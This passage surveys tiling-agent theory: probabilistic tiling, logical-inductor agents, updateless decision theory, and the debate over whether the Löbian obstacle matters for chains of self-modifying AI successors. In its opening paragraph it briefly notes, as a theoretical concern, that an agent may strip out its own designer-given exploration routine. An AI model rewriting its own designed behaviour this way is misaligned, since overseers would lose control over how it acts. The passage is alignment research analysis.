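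According to *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier tiling argument fails if the agent sometimes explores, because random actions do not always have the highest expected utility. Ed explores at a falling rate, so these steps do not affect the long-run average. But exploration lowers expected utility by the agent's present estimates, and Everitt and colleagues warned that a realistic agent may remove its exploration routine for that reason. The note commits the agent to keep exploring, so it does not show that the agent would choose to do so.

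### Logical inductors

Another result concerns agents whose probabilities come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including ones it has not had time to prove or refute, and improves them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, and no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from them without risking unlimited losses. Such an agent can be uncertain about its own future calculations, as the Vingean principle requires.

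In the result, the agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn and takes the action with the higher expected utility. Its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of actions, but a long enough initial sequence determines it to within any given margin. The agent compares its own future choices with those of a rival program that would take over for a fixed number of turns. In the long run, it expects to do at least as well by making its own choices. Since later actions affect total utility less and less, the comparison rescales utility so that the difference between actions doesn't vanish.

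The argument assumes that the agent comes to expect the same utility from "whatever action I take" as from the action it actually takes. The agent picks the action with the higher expected utility, so its choice is at least as good as the rival's. It then reasons the same way about its expectations on the next turn, and so on until the rival's turns run out.

The starting assumption resembles faith in joint argmax, and some environments violate it. Suppose the environment simulates the agent and punishes whichever action it takes. The agent learns to expect 0 from acting. It still expects ½ from action 0 and ½ from action 1, because each would have been rewarded if the agent had been about to take the other. The agent therefore has a reason to hand control to a program that the environment isn't simulating.

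The assumption must also hold after the rival has been in control for a few turns, in situations that the agent's own choices would not have led to. The agent has little experience of these situations, and even less of what happens after its code is rewritten. A ten-turn takeover can produce 1,024 sequences of actions, and a twenty-turn takeover can produce more than a million. The assumption has to hold for each sequence. The argument works for any fixed number of turns, but not for a number that keeps growing, because the agent may never have learned enough about all the sequences at once. Similarly, someone might be sure that steady swimming would get them to a distant island, but stay on land because they are not sure they would keep swimming the whole way.

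The most serious limit is that the rival's actions must be quick to compute in advance and may not depend on the environment or on the agent's own probabilities. The agent therefore learns to prefer itself only to programs it can simulate completely. A successor worth building would respond to observations its parent has not made, so the result does not cover it. The agent must also remember its past actions, since the argument can fail when the rival's turns extend beyond what the agent's later self remembers. Finally, the result assumes utility is a fixed function of the actions, which excludes problems such as Newcomb's, where someone has predicted the agent's choice.

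An agent that combined a logical inductor with updateless decision theory would have a further problem. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. An updateless agent that consulted only those probabilities would commit itself to plans it made before it could reason well. They sketch conditions that might fix this but have no theorem yet.

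### The dispute over the proof-based model

Soon after the 2013 report on tiling agents, critics questioned whether the Löbian obstacle is of much relevance to real systems. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without solving it. Programmers also routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no general method can decide such facts for all programs. A self-modifying system could restrict itself to changes that are easy to verify. For example, it could group the possible states of the world into a finite number of classes, list every transition between classes that a new program might cause, and check that none leads to a forbidden class. On this view, either AI systems will never need a solution to the obstacle, or their developers will find one in the ordinary course of their work.

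Defenders of the model agreed that one can often verify a particular program. They were concerned with a long chain of systems, in which the first has to justify building a second that will build a third, and so on to a millionth whose design principles nobody yet understands. Because the first system cannot check the millionth system line by line, it has to argue that each system builds only safe successors because its own reasoning is sound, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that argument.

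The defenders also doubted that ordinary human reasoning is reliable enough for the task. To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a billion independent changes, a system can accept a risk of only about one in ten billion per change. They knew of no way to reach such confidence without something like formal proof. They conceded that they could not point to a real system that runs into the obstacle, because nobody could yet write down a general AI.

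The critics' method works well when a parent can analyse its successor's code and needs only a few generations. It does not address the argument about long chains, because the finite list of transitions would have to cover successors that do not exist yet. But the defenders' argument depends on demanding near-certainty over a very long series of changes. A designer who accepts more risk, or expects to inspect the system every few generations, needs it less.

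The results for maximizers matter to this dispute because they separate two difficulties. The first is the Löbian obstacle, which in its strict form depends on formal proof or all-or-nothing belief, so probabilistic agents escape it. The second is that an agent needs to know how good a later choice will be, whether or not it relies on proof. Everitt and colleagues give their agent exact knowledge of this value, Demski and colleagues assume suitable expectations, and the logical inductor learns the value only for a limited range of rivals. A maximizer that only estimates the value can still build a successor, but Tětek and colleagues show how much it may eventually lose if its choices are slightly wrong.
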